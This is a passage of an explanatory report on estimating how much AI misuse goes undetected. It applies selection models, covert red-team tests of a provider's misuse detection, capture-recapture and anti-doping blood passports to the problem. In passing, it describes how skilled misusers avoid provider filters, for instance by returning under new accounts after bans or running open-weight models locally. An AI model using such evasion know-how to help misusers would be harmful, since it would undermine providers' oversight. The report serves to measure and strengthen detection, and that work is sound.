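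Suppose there are 1,000 misusers, of whom 900 are clumsy and 100 are skilled. Over a year, each clumsy misuser has a 30% chance of being detected and each skilled one has a 2% chance. The record would contain about 270 clumsy misusers and 2 skilled ones. Skilled misusers make up 10% of all misusers but only 0.7% of the record.

If both detection probabilities are known, dividing 270 by 0.30 and 2 by 0.02 recovers the true numbers, 900 clumsy actors and 100 skilled ones. Each recorded clumsy case represents about 3.3 actors, and each skilled case represents 50. Applying the 30% to all 272 cases gives only 907 actors and misses nearly all of the hidden skilled ones. Using the simple average of the probabilities across recorded cases, 29.8%, is little better because nearly all of those cases are clumsy. It gives 913 actors. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with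 Missing Covariates* (2026), a paper on counting deaths in Gaza, uses the correct average, the harmonic mean, which gives rare and hard-to-catch cases their full weight. Here the harmonic mean is 27.2%, and dividing 272 by 0.272 gives the true total of 1,000.

In practice nobody knows the skilled group's probability. If the record contains the same 2 skilled cases and 270 clumsy ones, the results depend almost entirely on what the analyst assumes:

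| Assumed detection probability of skilled actors | Skilled actors | All actors | Skilled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 910 | 1% |
| 2% | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.5% | 400 | 1,300 | 31% |

All three rows predict exactly the same record, so studying the record more closely can't show which of them is right. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) illustrates the problem with a single count of 100 cases. A population of 200 with a 50% detection probability fits that count well, and so does a population of 10,000 with a 1% probability. The best fit is a population of 100 with a 100% detection probability, because a count of exactly 100 is certain only in that case, so a standard statistical method without further assumptions would estimate that no cases were missed.

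Chance adds to the problem when there are so few cases. Even if an analyst knew that the probability of detecting a skilled actor was exactly 2%, a count of 2 would be compatible with about 12 to 360 skilled actors (95% interval). With 100 skilled actors, there is a 13% chance that a given year's record would contain none of them.

The model also assumes that analysts can sort detected cases into skilled and clumsy. This is hard because being caught is itself evidence of clumsiness. If analysts relabel every skilled actor who makes one mistake as clumsy, the skilled count drops to zero, leaving nothing to base the estimate on. A usable definition of skill would have to rest on something other than the mistake that led to detection, such as whether the actor used separate accounts and infrastructure for each target.

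### When a trend in cases is a trend in detection

If 100 skilled actors misuse AI each year and each has a 2% chance of being detected, 2 cases are recorded. Better filters that raise the chance to 6% would increase recorded cases to 6 with no increase in misusers. If instead the number of actors doubles to 200 while better concealment halves the chance to 1%, recorded cases stay at 2 and misuse appears flat.

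The *AI Hacking Incidents* ledger grew from 80 cases in 2025 to 177 by mid-November 2026. If an operation in 2026 was 2.2 times as likely to be noticed and written up, the same number of operations in both years would produce that rise. Detection probably doesn't explain all of it, but the ledger lacks the data to show how much it does explain. *The Agent Incident Registry* lists factors that shift such counts over time, including media attention, regulation, the number of users, and researchers' tools. It concludes that none of its own counts estimates how often incidents occur or how common they are.

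Averages taken from detected cases can go wrong in the same way. In their first study of phishing, Moore and Clayton measured how long fake websites survived, and the companies that banks paid to remove these sites thought the figures were much too high. A year later, Moore and Clayton compared the lists of two removal companies and found out why. Sites lasted 13 hours on average when the company responsible for removing them knew about them, but 112 hours when only its competitor had found them. Each company had judged its speed by the sites on its own list. An AI provider that measured how quickly it bans misusers, using only the misusers it had banned, would overestimate its speed for much the same reason.

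One partial remedy is to keep running last year's filter, unchanged, beside the new one and compare only what the old filter finds each year. This corrects for improvements in the filter, but not for misusers learning to avoid the old one.

### Planted tests

The most direct way to estimate a detection probability is to run a known number of operations and count how many get caught. A provider could hire a team to carry out mock attacks or frauds through ordinary accounts, against targets the team owns, without telling the staff who watch for misuse.

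Suppose the team runs 50 such operations and the provider catches none. The detection probability could still be above zero. If it were 5.8%, the chance of missing all 50 would be 0.942^50, or about 5%, so 5.8% is the 95% upper limit. When no test produces a detection, the rule of three approximates this limit by dividing three by the number of tests, which here gives 6%.

An upper limit on the detection probability gives a lower limit on the number of hidden actors. With 2 skilled actors in the record, a probability below 5.8% implies that there are probably at least 34 skilled actors, ignoring chance variation in the 2. The tests set no maximum, because they are also consistent with a detection probability of one in a million. Even one catch in 50 operations would leave a wide range, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to about 10.6%, or between 19 and 4,000 skilled actors. At a 2% detection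 probability, the team would have to run 1,000 operations to expect even 20 catches.

Planted operations may also differ from real ones, and the errors go in both directions. They have no real victims, so nobody reports them to a bank or the police, which makes the measured probability of detection too low. But testers tend to copy methods from published cases, which filters are built to catch, and this makes it too high. Testers also usually work for days from new accounts, while a real actor may have spent months learning what triggers a ban. The tests therefore measure the probability of detecting people who behave like the testers. They would be most useful if several teams with different levels of concealment skill ran them, so that the provider could see how quickly the probability falls as skill rises.

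Moore and Clayton avoided the problem of unrealistic criminals by submitting invented data to real ones. Phishing pages often email stolen passwords to an account that the criminal controls, known as a dropbox. On 1 June 2012 the researchers entered a different invented email address into each of 170 fake PayPal pages. An email provider they call WebCo then searched its incoming mail records for those addresses. It found them in messages from 28 of the pages (16.4%) to 17 dropboxes.

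The criminals rarely changed the subject lines of these emails, which were as distinctive as "PP ReZuLtZ", so the provider could search for other accounts that received similar messages. After allowing for people with several dropboxes, Moore and Clayton estimated that 20 to 29 criminals were using WebCo accounts against PayPal in July. They divided by 16.4% and got 122 to 164 criminals across all email providers. (Dividing 29 by 0.164 actually gives 177, so the range should be slightly wider.)

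This is the selection model with a measured probability instead of a guessed one. The researchers state that they assumed they had found every relevant subject line and recognised every criminal who used more than one dropbox. They also assumed that the sixth of the traffic they could see resembled the rest, which they call a "rather sweeping assumption". A cross-check gave some reassurance, since 274 of the 2,383 internet addresses hosting PayPal phishing pages, or 11.5%, had sent mail to a WebCo dropbox. But using 11.5% instead of 16.4% changes the estimate to 174 to 252 criminals. The 16.4% is also a share of phishing pages, while the researchers applied it to criminals. If WebCo's criminals ran more pages each than others did, the true number of criminals would be higher.

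A related method is to audit cases that the detector did not flag. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy in police reports of road crashes, had only one source of cases, so it estimated how many it had missed partly by checking reports that its system had not flagged. An AI provider could draw a random sample of unflagged accounts and have experts read them closely. If they read 3,000 and find no misuse, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the share of misusers at 0.1%, which could still mean 1,000 misusers among a million unflagged accounts. The experts can only find misuse that they would recognise, so the audit would also miss a skilled misuser whose requests all look innocent.

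### Overlap between two sources

When two organisations look for the same thing independently, the overlap between their lists shows roughly how much each misses. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in closed reservoirs. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch another batch. If a quarter of the second batch is marked, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of all the fish.

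If one list has A names, the other has B, and M names appear on both, the estimate is

N = AB / M

Suppose a provider identifies 120 operations, a security firm identifies 100, and 30 are on both lists. The provider found 30% of the operations the firm identified. If it also found 30% of all operations, there were 120 / 0.30 = 400 operations in total.

To estimate the number of undetected actors from the overlap between two lists, the population must stay the same between the two counts, and the entries must be matched correctly. The lists must also be independent, so that being on one doesn't change an actor's chance of being on the other, and every actor should be about equally easy to catch. *Counting the Uncounted* cites a 1995 review in which Hook and Regal name independence and equal catchability as the two assumptions that fail most often.

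All of these assumptions are doubtful for AI misuse. Providers and security firms warn each other, which makes their lists overlap more than independent lists would. If the provider in the example tells the firm about 30 more of its cases, the firm's list grows to 130 and the overlap to 60, and the estimate drops from 400 to 260 although the true number hasn't changed. The lists can also overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high, because a provider sees only people who use its own models, while a firm that investigates break-ins may often meet attackers who run private ones.

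Matching is also difficult because a provider lists accounts, while a security firm lists attacks on its clients. If the analyst misses half of the 30 matches, the estimate doubles to 800. Microsoft called the hotel Wi-Fi method CaptiveCrunch, while Anthropic called the Russian group behind it GTG-20006. If Anthropic had not pointed out the link, an analyst might have counted them as two unrelated operations.

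Unequal catchability is most harmful when the aim is to find skilled actors. Suppose there are 500 misusers, 300 clumsy and 200 skilled, and two independent sources each catch 40% of the clumsy and 2% of the skilled. Each source will catch about 120 clumsy actors and 4 skilled ones, 124 in all. The overlap will be about 48 clumsy actors (16% of 300) and almost no skilled ones (0.04% of 200, or 0.08). The estimated total is therefore 124 × 124 / 48.08, or about 320 misusers.

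The estimate of 320 is too low because it accurately covers the 300 clumsy actors but includes only 20 of the 200 skilled ones. It looks like a sensible correction because the two sources together saw only about 200 people. Estimating the skilled group separately would work in theory, but two lists of 4 people will have no one in common about 92% of the time, and the formula then divides by zero. If one person is on both lists, the estimate is 16, when the true number is 200.

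With three or more lists, statisticians can relax some of the assumptions by modelling the tendency of any two sources to find the same cases. The British government used this method, called multiple systems estimation, to estimate that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) reproduces the data. Police, charities and other bodies had identified 2,744 people, of whom only 221 were on more than one list, so the estimate of unseen victims depends entirely on how those 221 were spread across the lists. Silverman, who produced the original estimate, later reported in *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery* that a small share of the possible models gave rather different answers.

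Any estimate of the total depends on an assumption about how the people on no list relate to the people on at least one, and no data can test that assumption, however many lists there are. Binette and Steorts trace the argument over such assumptions back nearly two hundred years. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show that models which fit the observed lists equally well can give very different totals. They take the strictest position, that researchers who can't justify an assumption from what they know about the case should publish no estimate.

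### What happened when researchers tried this on cybercrime

The study of Dutch ransomware by Meurs and colleagues is probably the closest model for applying the method to AI misuse. They linked three lists of attacks on companies from 2019 to 2022: 434 police reports, 69 cases from the country's leading firm for dealing with such attacks, and 61 victims named on websites where criminals publish the data of companies that don't pay. Removing duplicates left 477 attacks.

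| Company size | Attacks on at least one list | On two or more lists | Estimated unseen attacks | Range across the models they tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 250 employees) | 57 | 19 | 81 | 72–169 |
| Medium (51–250) | 88 | 27 | 131 | 111–274 |
| Small (up to 50) | 332 | 12 | 2,373 | 751–11,978 |

The three lists together contained about 41% of the estimated attacks on large companies and 40% of those on medium ones. Meurs and colleagues call the estimate for small companies unreliable. Only 12 of the 332 attacks were on more than one list, so a slightly different model could change the estimate by a large factor. The researchers chose their preferred model by one common statistical criterion, but another favoured a model with an estimate of 11,978 unseen attacks on small companies, which they rejected as unrealistic. That model also roughly doubles the estimate of unseen attacks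 on large companies, from 81 to 169, though a separate analysis without the small companies again gave 81.

The researchers' figures imply that 1.3% of large companies suffered an attack each year, while the government's survey averaged 3.2% for 2021 and 2022. The researchers concluded that the two agreed, but the match is loose. They point out that the survey may include failed attacks and companies harmed only through a supplier. But unequal catchability would also produce this gap, because a company that pays quickly, tells nobody and hires a different firm to clean up would appear on none of the three lists.

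Ransomware is also an unusually easy crime to count, because the attacker has to announce it to the victim. But none of the three lists was built to record AI use. The same method could estimate how many ransomware attacks there were in 2026, but not how many involved AI, unless all three sources began to look for it in the same way.

Other researchers have counted offenders rather than attacks. In a master's thesis, Macdonald (2016) estimated the number of buyers, sellers, money launderers and helpers on three websites dealing in stolen financial data, and concluded that the market was much larger than anyone could observe directly. Few people appeared on more than one site, which made the overlap between sites a weak basis for an estimate, so Macdonald relied on how often the same person turned up.

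*A Stochastic Model for Estimating the Number of Offenders and Targets* (Pihur, 2022) similarly estimates the number of offenders on Snapchat, the messaging service where Pihur worked. Users report people who harass or offend them, so the company knows how many offenders received one report, two reports and so on, but not how many received none. Pihur assumed that every target is equally likely to report, and that the number of targets per offender follows a power law, in which most offenders have few targets and a small number have very many. Under those assumptions, Pihur could use the number of reports each known offender received to calculate the share of offenders nobody reported. Dividing the number of reported offenders by the share who were reported then gives the total.

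Pihur acknowledges that without such assumptions the problem has no single solution. In simulations, the method worked well when targets reported more than 1% of the time and became erratic at 1%. But the simulated data followed the model's own assumptions, so the test could not show whether real offenders follow them too. A skilled fraudster who picks targets unlikely to notice the fraud would break the assumption of equal reporting, and the model would underestimate the number of victims because so few reported.

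### Lower bounds, and people with no chance of capture

If the total is out of reach, a minimum may still be useful. Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, developed a method for populations in which some members are harder to catch than others. It needs only the number of people caught exactly once, f₁, and the number caught exactly twice, f₂. The estimated number never caught is

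f₁² / (2f₂)

If 60 people were caught once, 20 twice and 10 more often, the method adds 60² / (2 × 20) = 90 unseen people to the 90 on record, for a total of at least 180. The reasoning is that if hardly anyone is caught more than once, the people caught are probably only a small part of the population.

The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events happen at a steady rate. If each of N people is caught λ times on average, about Ne^(−λ) people are never caught, Nλe^(−λ) are caught once and Nλ²e^(−λ)/2 are caught twice. Squaring the second quantity and dividing by twice the third gives the first. When some people are easier to catch than others, the formula underestimates how many are never caught, so it gives a minimum. In the example with 300 clumsy and 200 skilled misusers, the version of the formula for two sources gives the same 320 as before,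 which is far too low as an estimate of the total of 500 but correct as a minimum.

The estimated minimum can be too high if catching people changes whether they can be caught again. Böhning, Kaskasamkul and van der Heijden, in *A modification of Chao's lower bound estimator in the case of one-inflation*, simulated a population of 1,000 in which half could be caught once and never again. The formula estimated that at least 2,434 people had escaped detection, when the true number was 186.

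AI providers create this situation every time they ban someone. A misuser who gives up after a ban stays in the records as a person caught once. One who returns under another name, goes unrecognised and is caught again is recorded as two people caught once. Both cases raise f₁, and because the formula squares f₁, the estimate can end up far above the true number, even though it is supposed to be a minimum. Böhning and colleagues propose a version that uses only people caught twice and three times. For domestic violence in the Netherlands in 2009, where police had identified 17,662 offenders, this reduced the estimated number of unseen offenders from 117,577 to 48,527. A provider could use the same correction only if it could reliably link new accounts to people it had banned before, and it would fail to do so most often with skilled misusers.

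No version of the method can count people who have no chance of being caught. Suppose 1,000 misusers run open-weight models on their own computers and attack people who never notice. They add nothing to f₁ or f₂, so the minimum is the same whether they exist or not. It is still a correct minimum, but the real total may be far higher. *Estimating population sizes with the Rasch model* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2016) reaches a similar result for several lists that differ in how effective they are: we can estimate a minimum for the odds that a person goes unseen, but the data can't determine the odds themselves. Putting a maximum on the number of skilled misusers would take evidence from outside the record of who got caught.

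## How anti-doping estimates hidden doping from blood and performance

A drug that makes an athlete faster has to change the athlete's body, and the change often remains after the drug is gone. Blood markers of that change can help judge whether one athlete has doped or estimate how common doping is in a group of athletes.

Much of this work concerns erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. Athletes can blood dope by taking manufactured EPO, which closely resembles the body's own. They can also store some of their own blood and put it back before a race, a form of blood doping that involves no foreign substance.

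Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*, tested how well different methods detect EPO. They gave 48 trained cyclists weekly injections of either EPO or a placebo for eight weeks. Two urine tests detected EPO in 64% and 59% of the usable samples from cyclists on the drug, and worked best two to six days after an injection. A method modelled on the Athlete Biological Passport flagged 21 of the 23 cyclists on EPO who completed the trial. The comparison somewhat favours the passport, because its figure is based on a series of samples from each cyclist, while the urine figures are for single samples. The doses were also large, with a target of raising haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen, by 10–15%.

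### How the passport works for one athlete

Before the passport, some sports set one upper limit for all men and another for all women. Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić (2024), in *Athlete biological passport*, give the men's haemoglobin limit as 175 grams per litre of blood (g/L), so a man whose natural level was 140 could dope up to 174 without exceeding the limit. Such a limit can also flag clean athletes whose levels are naturally high. The men's limit for the share of blood volume made up of red cells was 50%, but about 10% of elite male rowers naturally exceed 51%.

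The passport replaces the common limit with a personal one. A tester takes a blood sample, and a laboratory machine counts and measures the cells. Software then follows two main markers. One is the haemoglobin concentration, and the other is the OFF-score:

OFF-score = haemoglobin in g/L − 60 × √(reticulocyte percentage)

Reticulocytes are newly made red cells. An athlete with haemoglobin of 146 and 1% reticulocytes has an OFF-score of 86. If the athlete takes EPO for some weeks and then stops, the body has more red cells than it needs and makes fewer new ones. Haemoglobin might then be 160 and reticulocytes 0.4%, for an OFF-score of 122. So the score can stay high after the drug has left the body.

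The software also tracks the reticulocyte percentage and the Abnormal Blood Profile Score, which combines seven blood values. Statisticians developed this score using blood from doped and clean people. Clean athletes usually score below zero, and only about 1 in 1,000 clean men scores above 1. Separate parts of the passport screen for steroids and growth hormone.

An athlete's normal range is unknown at first, so the software starts with the range found in comparable clean people, taking account of sex, age, ancestry, type of sport and time at altitude. Each new result moves the expected range towards the athlete's own level. The range usually narrows too, because one person's blood varies less over time than blood varies between people. This kind of updating is called Bayesian.

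Heuberger and colleagues did not have the official software, so they wrote simpler formulas that work in a similar way. The first range is the population average plus or minus three standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely values spread). After that, the centre of the range is the average of the population figure and all the athlete's results so far, while the width depends less and less on the population's spread and more on the athlete's own. With a population average of 146, a standard deviation of 9 and four invented results, the formulas give:

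| Test | Expected range before the test (g/L) | Result (g/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119–173 | 142 |
| 2 | 123–165 | 144 |
| 3 | 131–157 | 141 |
| 4 | 137–150 | 158 |

The fourth result, 158, is well outside the range, although it would have been within the range at either of the first two tests. *The Athlete Biological Passport* (Sottas, Robinson and colleagues, 2011) applies the official model to an elite cyclist, whose limits narrowed from 124–172 g/L to 121–150 g/L over nine tests. The authorities later convicted the cyclist of using a variant of EPO.

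The personal range greatly increases sensitivity. With specificity fixed at 99.9%, Robinson, Sottas and colleagues found 3 true cases using a population limit on haemoglobin, and up to 11 times as many using the Bayesian model.

### What happens after a flag

The software flags a main marker when it falls outside the central 99% of the athlete's expected range. A clean athlete therefore has about a 1% chance of a false flag on a given marker at each test. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false flag on that marker over ten tests is nearly 10%. With thousands of athletes in the system, many flags will be false.

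For this reason, a flag only starts an inquiry. Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 International Standard for Results Management*, an expert who doesn't know the athlete's identity classifies the profile as normal, suspicious, likely doping or likely a medical condition. If the verdict is "likely doping", two more experts review the same data without knowing the first expert's conclusion. If the three disagree, the profile counts as suspicious and the athlete can expect more tests. If they all agree on likely doping, they study a fuller file, and the athlete can offer an explanation. If they still agree that doping is highly likely, the athlete faces a charge.

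These safeguards haven't ended disputes. *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* defends an athlete whose haemoglobin was outside their personal range in two of 43 valid samples, one of them taken after a legal blood donation. All 43 were within the normal range for the population. The passport can thus put an athlete under suspicion for values that would be ordinary in someone else, and it must do this to catch people who dope within the population's limits.

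Flags also help testers decide whom to test for drugs, and when. In an interview (Gault 2020, *Q&A*), the anti-doping researcher Sergei Iljukov says positive tests for EPO rose dramatically after the passport was introduced because testers used it to choose their targets. Some of the passport's successes therefore appear in the statistics as ordinary positive tests.

### Estimating a rate without identifying anyone

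To estimate how common doping is, researchers can compare a whole group's blood values with those expected of clean athletes, rather than checking each athlete against a personal range. Sottas, Robinson and colleagues (2011) give an example in *Prevalence of Blood Doping in Samples Collected from Elite Track and Field Athletes*. Among clean white male endurance athletes who live at low altitude, haemoglobin averages 146 g/L with a standard deviation of 9. About 4 in a group of 200 should have a value above 164, though chance could make it anything from 1 to 9. If 30 do, then 21 to 29 of the high values are unexplained, or 11% to 15% of the group. Doping is the most likely cause if diseases that raise haemoglobin are rare.

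Nobody can tell which of the 30 doped, and banning them all would probably punish several clean athletes. The group's doping rate can still be estimated, but the estimate depends on the figures for clean athletes. If their true average were 150 instead of 146, about 12 of the 200 would exceed 164 naturally, and the excess would drop from about 26 to 18.

The excess also misses dopers who stay below the cut-off, such as a man who raises his haemoglobin from 135 to 155. Sottas and colleagues therefore used the whole distribution of the Abnormal Blood Profile Score, with two measures they call M1 and M2.

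Both measures use cumulative curves, which give the share of samples at or below each score. Doping raises scores, so a smaller share of a doped group's samples falls below any given score, and the group's curve is lower. M1 is the largest vertical gap between the reference curve for no doping and the curve for the group under study. If 95% of clean samples score below −0.5 but only 80% of the group's samples do, and the gap is no wider anywhere else, M1 is 15%.

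M1 is a minimum. Call the true share of doped samples π. The observed curve is then a mixture of the clean and doped curves, and at every score

clean curve − observed curve = π × (clean curve − doped curve)

The clean and doped curves can never be more than 100 percentage points apart, so the gap can't exceed π. It equals π only if some score perfectly separates doped samples from clean ones. M1 can still be too high because of chance in small groups or an inaccurate reference curve.

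M2 also requires a reference curve for doped athletes:

M2 = (area between the clean and observed curves) / (area between the clean and doped curves)

The area between two such curves equals the difference between the groups' average scores. M2 therefore measures how far the group's average lies from the clean average towards the doped one, as a fraction of the gap between them. In an invented example, clean samples average −1.0, doped samples average 0.6 and the group averages −0.76. The group's average is 0.24 above the clean average and the full gap is 1.6, so M2 is 15%.

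Researchers drew the doped curve from clinical trials in which volunteers received known amounts of the drug and a control group received none. The researchers couldn't have used competitors' blood, because they don't know for certain which competitors are doping. M2 would be impossible without these trials, which showed what doped blood looks like independently of who gets caught.

The M2 curve assumes that athletes dope as the volunteers did, with small, repeated doses of EPO, but they may not. If real dopers take less, so that their average score rises by 0.8 instead of 1.6, M2 will be half the true rate. If they take more, M2 will be too high. Calculating M1 requires no assumption about the dose, although smaller doses also make it fall further below the true rate.

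### Results from 7,289 blood samples

Sottas and colleagues applied both measures to 7,289 samples that athletics officials collected from 2,737 athletes between 2001 and 2009. They did not name the countries.

| Samples | Number | M1 (95% interval) | M2 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,289 | 14% (12–16) | 14% (12–16) |
| Endurance events | 4,999 | 18% (15–22) | 19% (16–22) |
| Other events | 1,329 | 3% (0–8) | 1% (0–3) |
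| Men from country A | 205 | 48% (35–63) | 78% (54–99) |
| Women from country D | 103 | 1% (0–11) | 0% (0–3) |

The pattern fits blood doping, which mainly helps endurance athletes. Countries with high estimates for men also tended to have high estimates for women, which would be unlikely if the estimates were just noise. But the overall figure of 14% describes few individual groups well, since M1 ranged from 1% to 48%.

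Country D also provided a check on the laboratory work. In a closely matched set of samples taken after 2006, none of the 84 from women in a group including country D had a score above zero, compared with 19 of 67 (28%) from women in country A. Officials tested both groups under the same rules, so faulty transport or a badly adjusted machine is unlikely to explain the difference. When Sottas and colleagues used the country D group instead of the calculated curve as the clean reference, M2 for country A was 43%, close to the 45-point gap in M1 between the two countries' women in the full data.

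Disease can't explain such figures either. The best-known disorder that raises red cell counts affects about 22 people in 100,000, so while one athlete may have a rare disease, a fifth of a team almost certainly doesn't. Common inherited conditions such as thalassaemia lower the score.

The percentages refer to samples rather than athletes, which is a serious limitation. Officials retested athletes whose first results looked abnormal, so those athletes supplied more than their share of samples, which makes the estimate higher than it would be for athletes. Athletes who dope can also give normal samples between courses of a drug, which lowers the estimate. Sottas and colleagues show the passport of a runner who probably doped, in which at least 4 of 11 tests looked normal.

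### Two championships and a shift between laboratories

Faiss and colleagues avoided repeated samples by using one from each competitor at two world championships, Daegu in 2011 and Moscow in 2013. The 3,683 samples included 569 from endurance athletes in Daegu and 653 in Moscow. Using the same ratio of areas as M2, they estimated that 18% of endurance athletes were blood doping in 2011 (95% interval 14–22%) and 15% in 2013 (12–19%). The survey at Daegu gave a much higher figure, but it covered every kind of doping and every event.

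The researchers had expected doping to fall after athletics adopted the passport in 2011. The overall estimate fell from 18% to 15%, but the drop was too small to rule out chance. The estimate fell from 22% to 12% among women and rose from 15% to 17% among men, and neither change was statistically significant.

Estimates for individual countries changed more. Country N went from 74% to 9%, while country L went from 0% to 27%. But most of these figures are very uncertain because there were so few athletes from each country. The estimate for country O in 2011 came from ten athletes and had an interval of 18% to 114%. Rates above 100% are impossible, but the calculation can produce them when a small team's average is higher than that of the doped reference group.

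To compare the two events, Faiss and colleagues had to correct for several factors unrelated to doping. Women's scores averaged 0.71 lower than men's. Afternoon samples scored 0.18 lower than morning samples, and evening samples scored 0.28 lower. Without the time-of-day correction, a team that tested mostly in the evening would have looked cleaner than one that tested mostly in the morning.

Scores throughout the range were also 0.16 lower in Moscow than in Daegu, with no apparent biological reason. A team from the Lausanne laboratory ran the analyses in Daegu, and the Moscow laboratory ran them in 2013, using the same type of machine and the same procedures. Even a shift this small could have changed the conclusion. In the invented example above, where doped samples average 1.6 more than clean ones, lowering every score by 0.16 cuts M2 by 10 percentage points. An estimate of 15% would become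 5%, and the passport would seem to have eliminated most blood doping in two years.

If scores were lower in Moscow partly because athletes were doping less, correcting for the whole shift would hide some of that improvement. Faiss and colleagues reduced this risk by basing the clean reference curve on athletes in non-endurance events, who have less reason to blood dope. But no group of elite athletes is known to be completely clean. If some of the sprinters and throwers were blood doping, the reference curve would be too close to the doped one and the estimates would be too low.

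The researchers had to guess more about altitude training, which stimulates red cell production. They had no record of where athletes had trained before Daegu, so they assumed that half of the endurance athletes had been below 1,000 metres and divided the rest among higher bands. If more athletes had trained at high altitude than the researchers assumed, some of the apparent doping could have been an effect of altitude.

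### Performance as a marker

Athletes dope to perform better, so doping should also affect their results. Hopker, Griffin and colleagues (2023), in *Competitive performance as a discriminator of doping status in elite athletes*, modelled the careers of more than 12,000 runners at 100 and 800 metres. They estimated each runner's performance by age, allowing for conditions such as wind, and subtracted the average for runners of the same age to get what they call excess performance. A sprinter who is always 0.3 seconds faster than others of the same age has a large excess but may simply be talented. The risk score therefore depends on how much the excess grows in a year, and it is high for runners who are probably improving faster than three quarters of their peers.

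Hopker and colleagues tested whether these scores were higher among runners who received a doping sanction within the next three, five or eight years. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sanctioned runner has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsanctioned one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The abstract reports 0.78 to 0.80, but the results section gives lower values, 0.65 to 0.70 at ages 19 to 23 and 0.55 to 0.65 at ages 24 to 29. Scores with this accuracy might help testers decide whom to test next, but they are far too weak to justify accusing anyone. The analysis also included few sanctioned runners, no more than 20 at any age for the three-year period.

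Uncaught dopers complicate the test, because the model appears to be wrong whenever it correctly gives one of them a high score. Hopker and colleagues worked out how much this matters:

observed AUC = (1 − r) × 0.5 + r × true AUC

Here r is the share of unsanctioned runners who are clean. If 21.2% of runners dope and a tenth of those get caught, r is about 0.81, and an observed AUC of 0.75 implies a true AUC of 0.81.

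This adjustment assumes that every doper is equally likely to be caught. Suppose the runners who were caught tended to improve suddenly, while more careful dopers spread their gains over several seasons. The model would then be worse at finding the careful ones than its score suggests, because checking a marker against known offenders shows only how well it finds people like them.

Performance can still help testers decide whom to test. *Application of the Athlete's Performance Passport for Doping Control* (Iljukov, Bermon and Schumacher, 2018) describes an athlete whose results departed from a model's predictions. Testers then took more blood samples, and the passport led to a suspension.

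Performance can also reveal changes across a whole group. In *Association Between Implementation of the Athlete Biological Passport and Female Elite Runners' Performance*, Iljukov, Kauppi and colleagues (2020) compared the eight best women's times at each year's Russian championships in 2008–2012 with those in 2013–2017, when the passport was in full use. Average times became 2.0% slower at 800 metres, 2.2% at 1,500, 3.4% at 5,000 and 2.6% at 10,000. In the 3,000-metre steeplechase they were only 0.4% slower, which could have been chance. The number of women who met the standard for major international events fell from 75 to 50, even though athletics had relaxed those standards in 2015. Forty of the original 75 (53%) eventually received doping sanctions.

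The slowdown was about as large as the 1% to 4% gains that older experiments found when elite runners received transfusions of their own blood. This is probably as close as sport gets to measuring uplift, because it compares similar athletes' results with easier and harder access to doping. But the study has no comparison country, and the slowdown could have other explanations. Bans removed many of the fastest runners, which would slow the average even if everyone else doped as before. The next generation may also have been less talented. Iljukov and colleagues reply that none of the banned runners who later returned matched their earlier bests, but those runners were also older by then.

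Longer trends are even harder to interpret. *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* cites studies that found professional cycling sped up rapidly after EPO arrived in the late 1980s and slowed after 2004, as enforcement increased, but training and equipment also changed over those years. Iljukov insists in the interview with Gault that an excellent performance does not prove wrongdoing.

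### Small doses and other blind spots

Athletes responded to better tests by taking smaller doses of EPO more often. *Altitude and Erythropoietin* describes a trial in which ten athletes took small doses twice a week for eight weeks, and the passport flagged none of them. Such doses can raise total haemoglobin in the body by up to 10%, and a 5% rise is enough to improve performance at sea level. The trial took no samples after the athletes stopped, when the passport might have caught some of them. Small doses can also disguise a transfusion. Extra blood normally lowers the reticulocyte count, and a little EPO raises it again.

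Group data can reveal changes in doping methods. *The Critical Power Model* reports that in blood data from 2001 to 2009, abnormally high reticulocyte counts, a sign of current EPO use, became less common after the urine test for EPO was introduced. Abnormally low counts, which can follow a transfusion, then became more common until the passport was introduced, when they also declined. Many athletes apparently changed methods each time.

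The passport still limits what these athletes can gain. Iljukov told Gault he doubted that Russian athletics had changed its culture within a couple of years, but said athletes could no longer blood dope in the same amounts. A method that catches few careful dopers may therefore still reduce how much they benefit from doping, and a count of sanctions would not show that reduction.

Group data can in principle detect changes too small to flag in any individual. Suppose that 20% of 600 endurance athletes raise their haemoglobin by 5 g/L. Most of them would stay within their personal limits, but the group's average would rise by 1 g/L, nearly three times the typical chance error in the average of a group that size. To detect that rise, however, testers need to know what the average would have been without doping. Between Daegu and Moscow, average haemoglobin fell by 3 g/L, which Faiss and colleagues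 attribute to measurement. Testing more athletes would reduce the chance error but would not correct such a shift.

Ordinary changes in the body can be just as large. According to Dragčević and colleagues, a long stay at altitude can raise haemoglobin by about 9 g/L, and the increase disappears within two weeks of returning to sea level. Endurance training adds fluid to the blood, which lowers the haemoglobin concentration even if the total amount of haemoglobin stays the same. Because the passport measures concentration, extra fluid can hide an increase in red cells, and dehydration can look like one. Widening the limits to allow for these changes would let more small doses go undetected.

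A doper's personal range can also be wrong from the start. Iljukov says that a baseline takes at least three samples. If an athlete is already doping steadily when testers collect those samples, the expected range will settle around doped values, and a later sample may stand out only if the athlete stops. Population data help detect only values that are unusual for anyone.

Finally, the passport covers only athletes chosen for testing. Iljukov points out that a Swedish or Finnish woman who runs 800 metres in under 2:02 would be in the programme, while many equally fast Americans would not, because the United States has so many runners at that level and concentrates on the best. Even for athletes in the programme, the blood markers are of little use for detecting drugs that don't affect red cells. A sprinter on any dose of steroids is therefore left out of the 18% estimate for Daegu.

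## Which traces skilled AI use could leave in attack, fraud and text data

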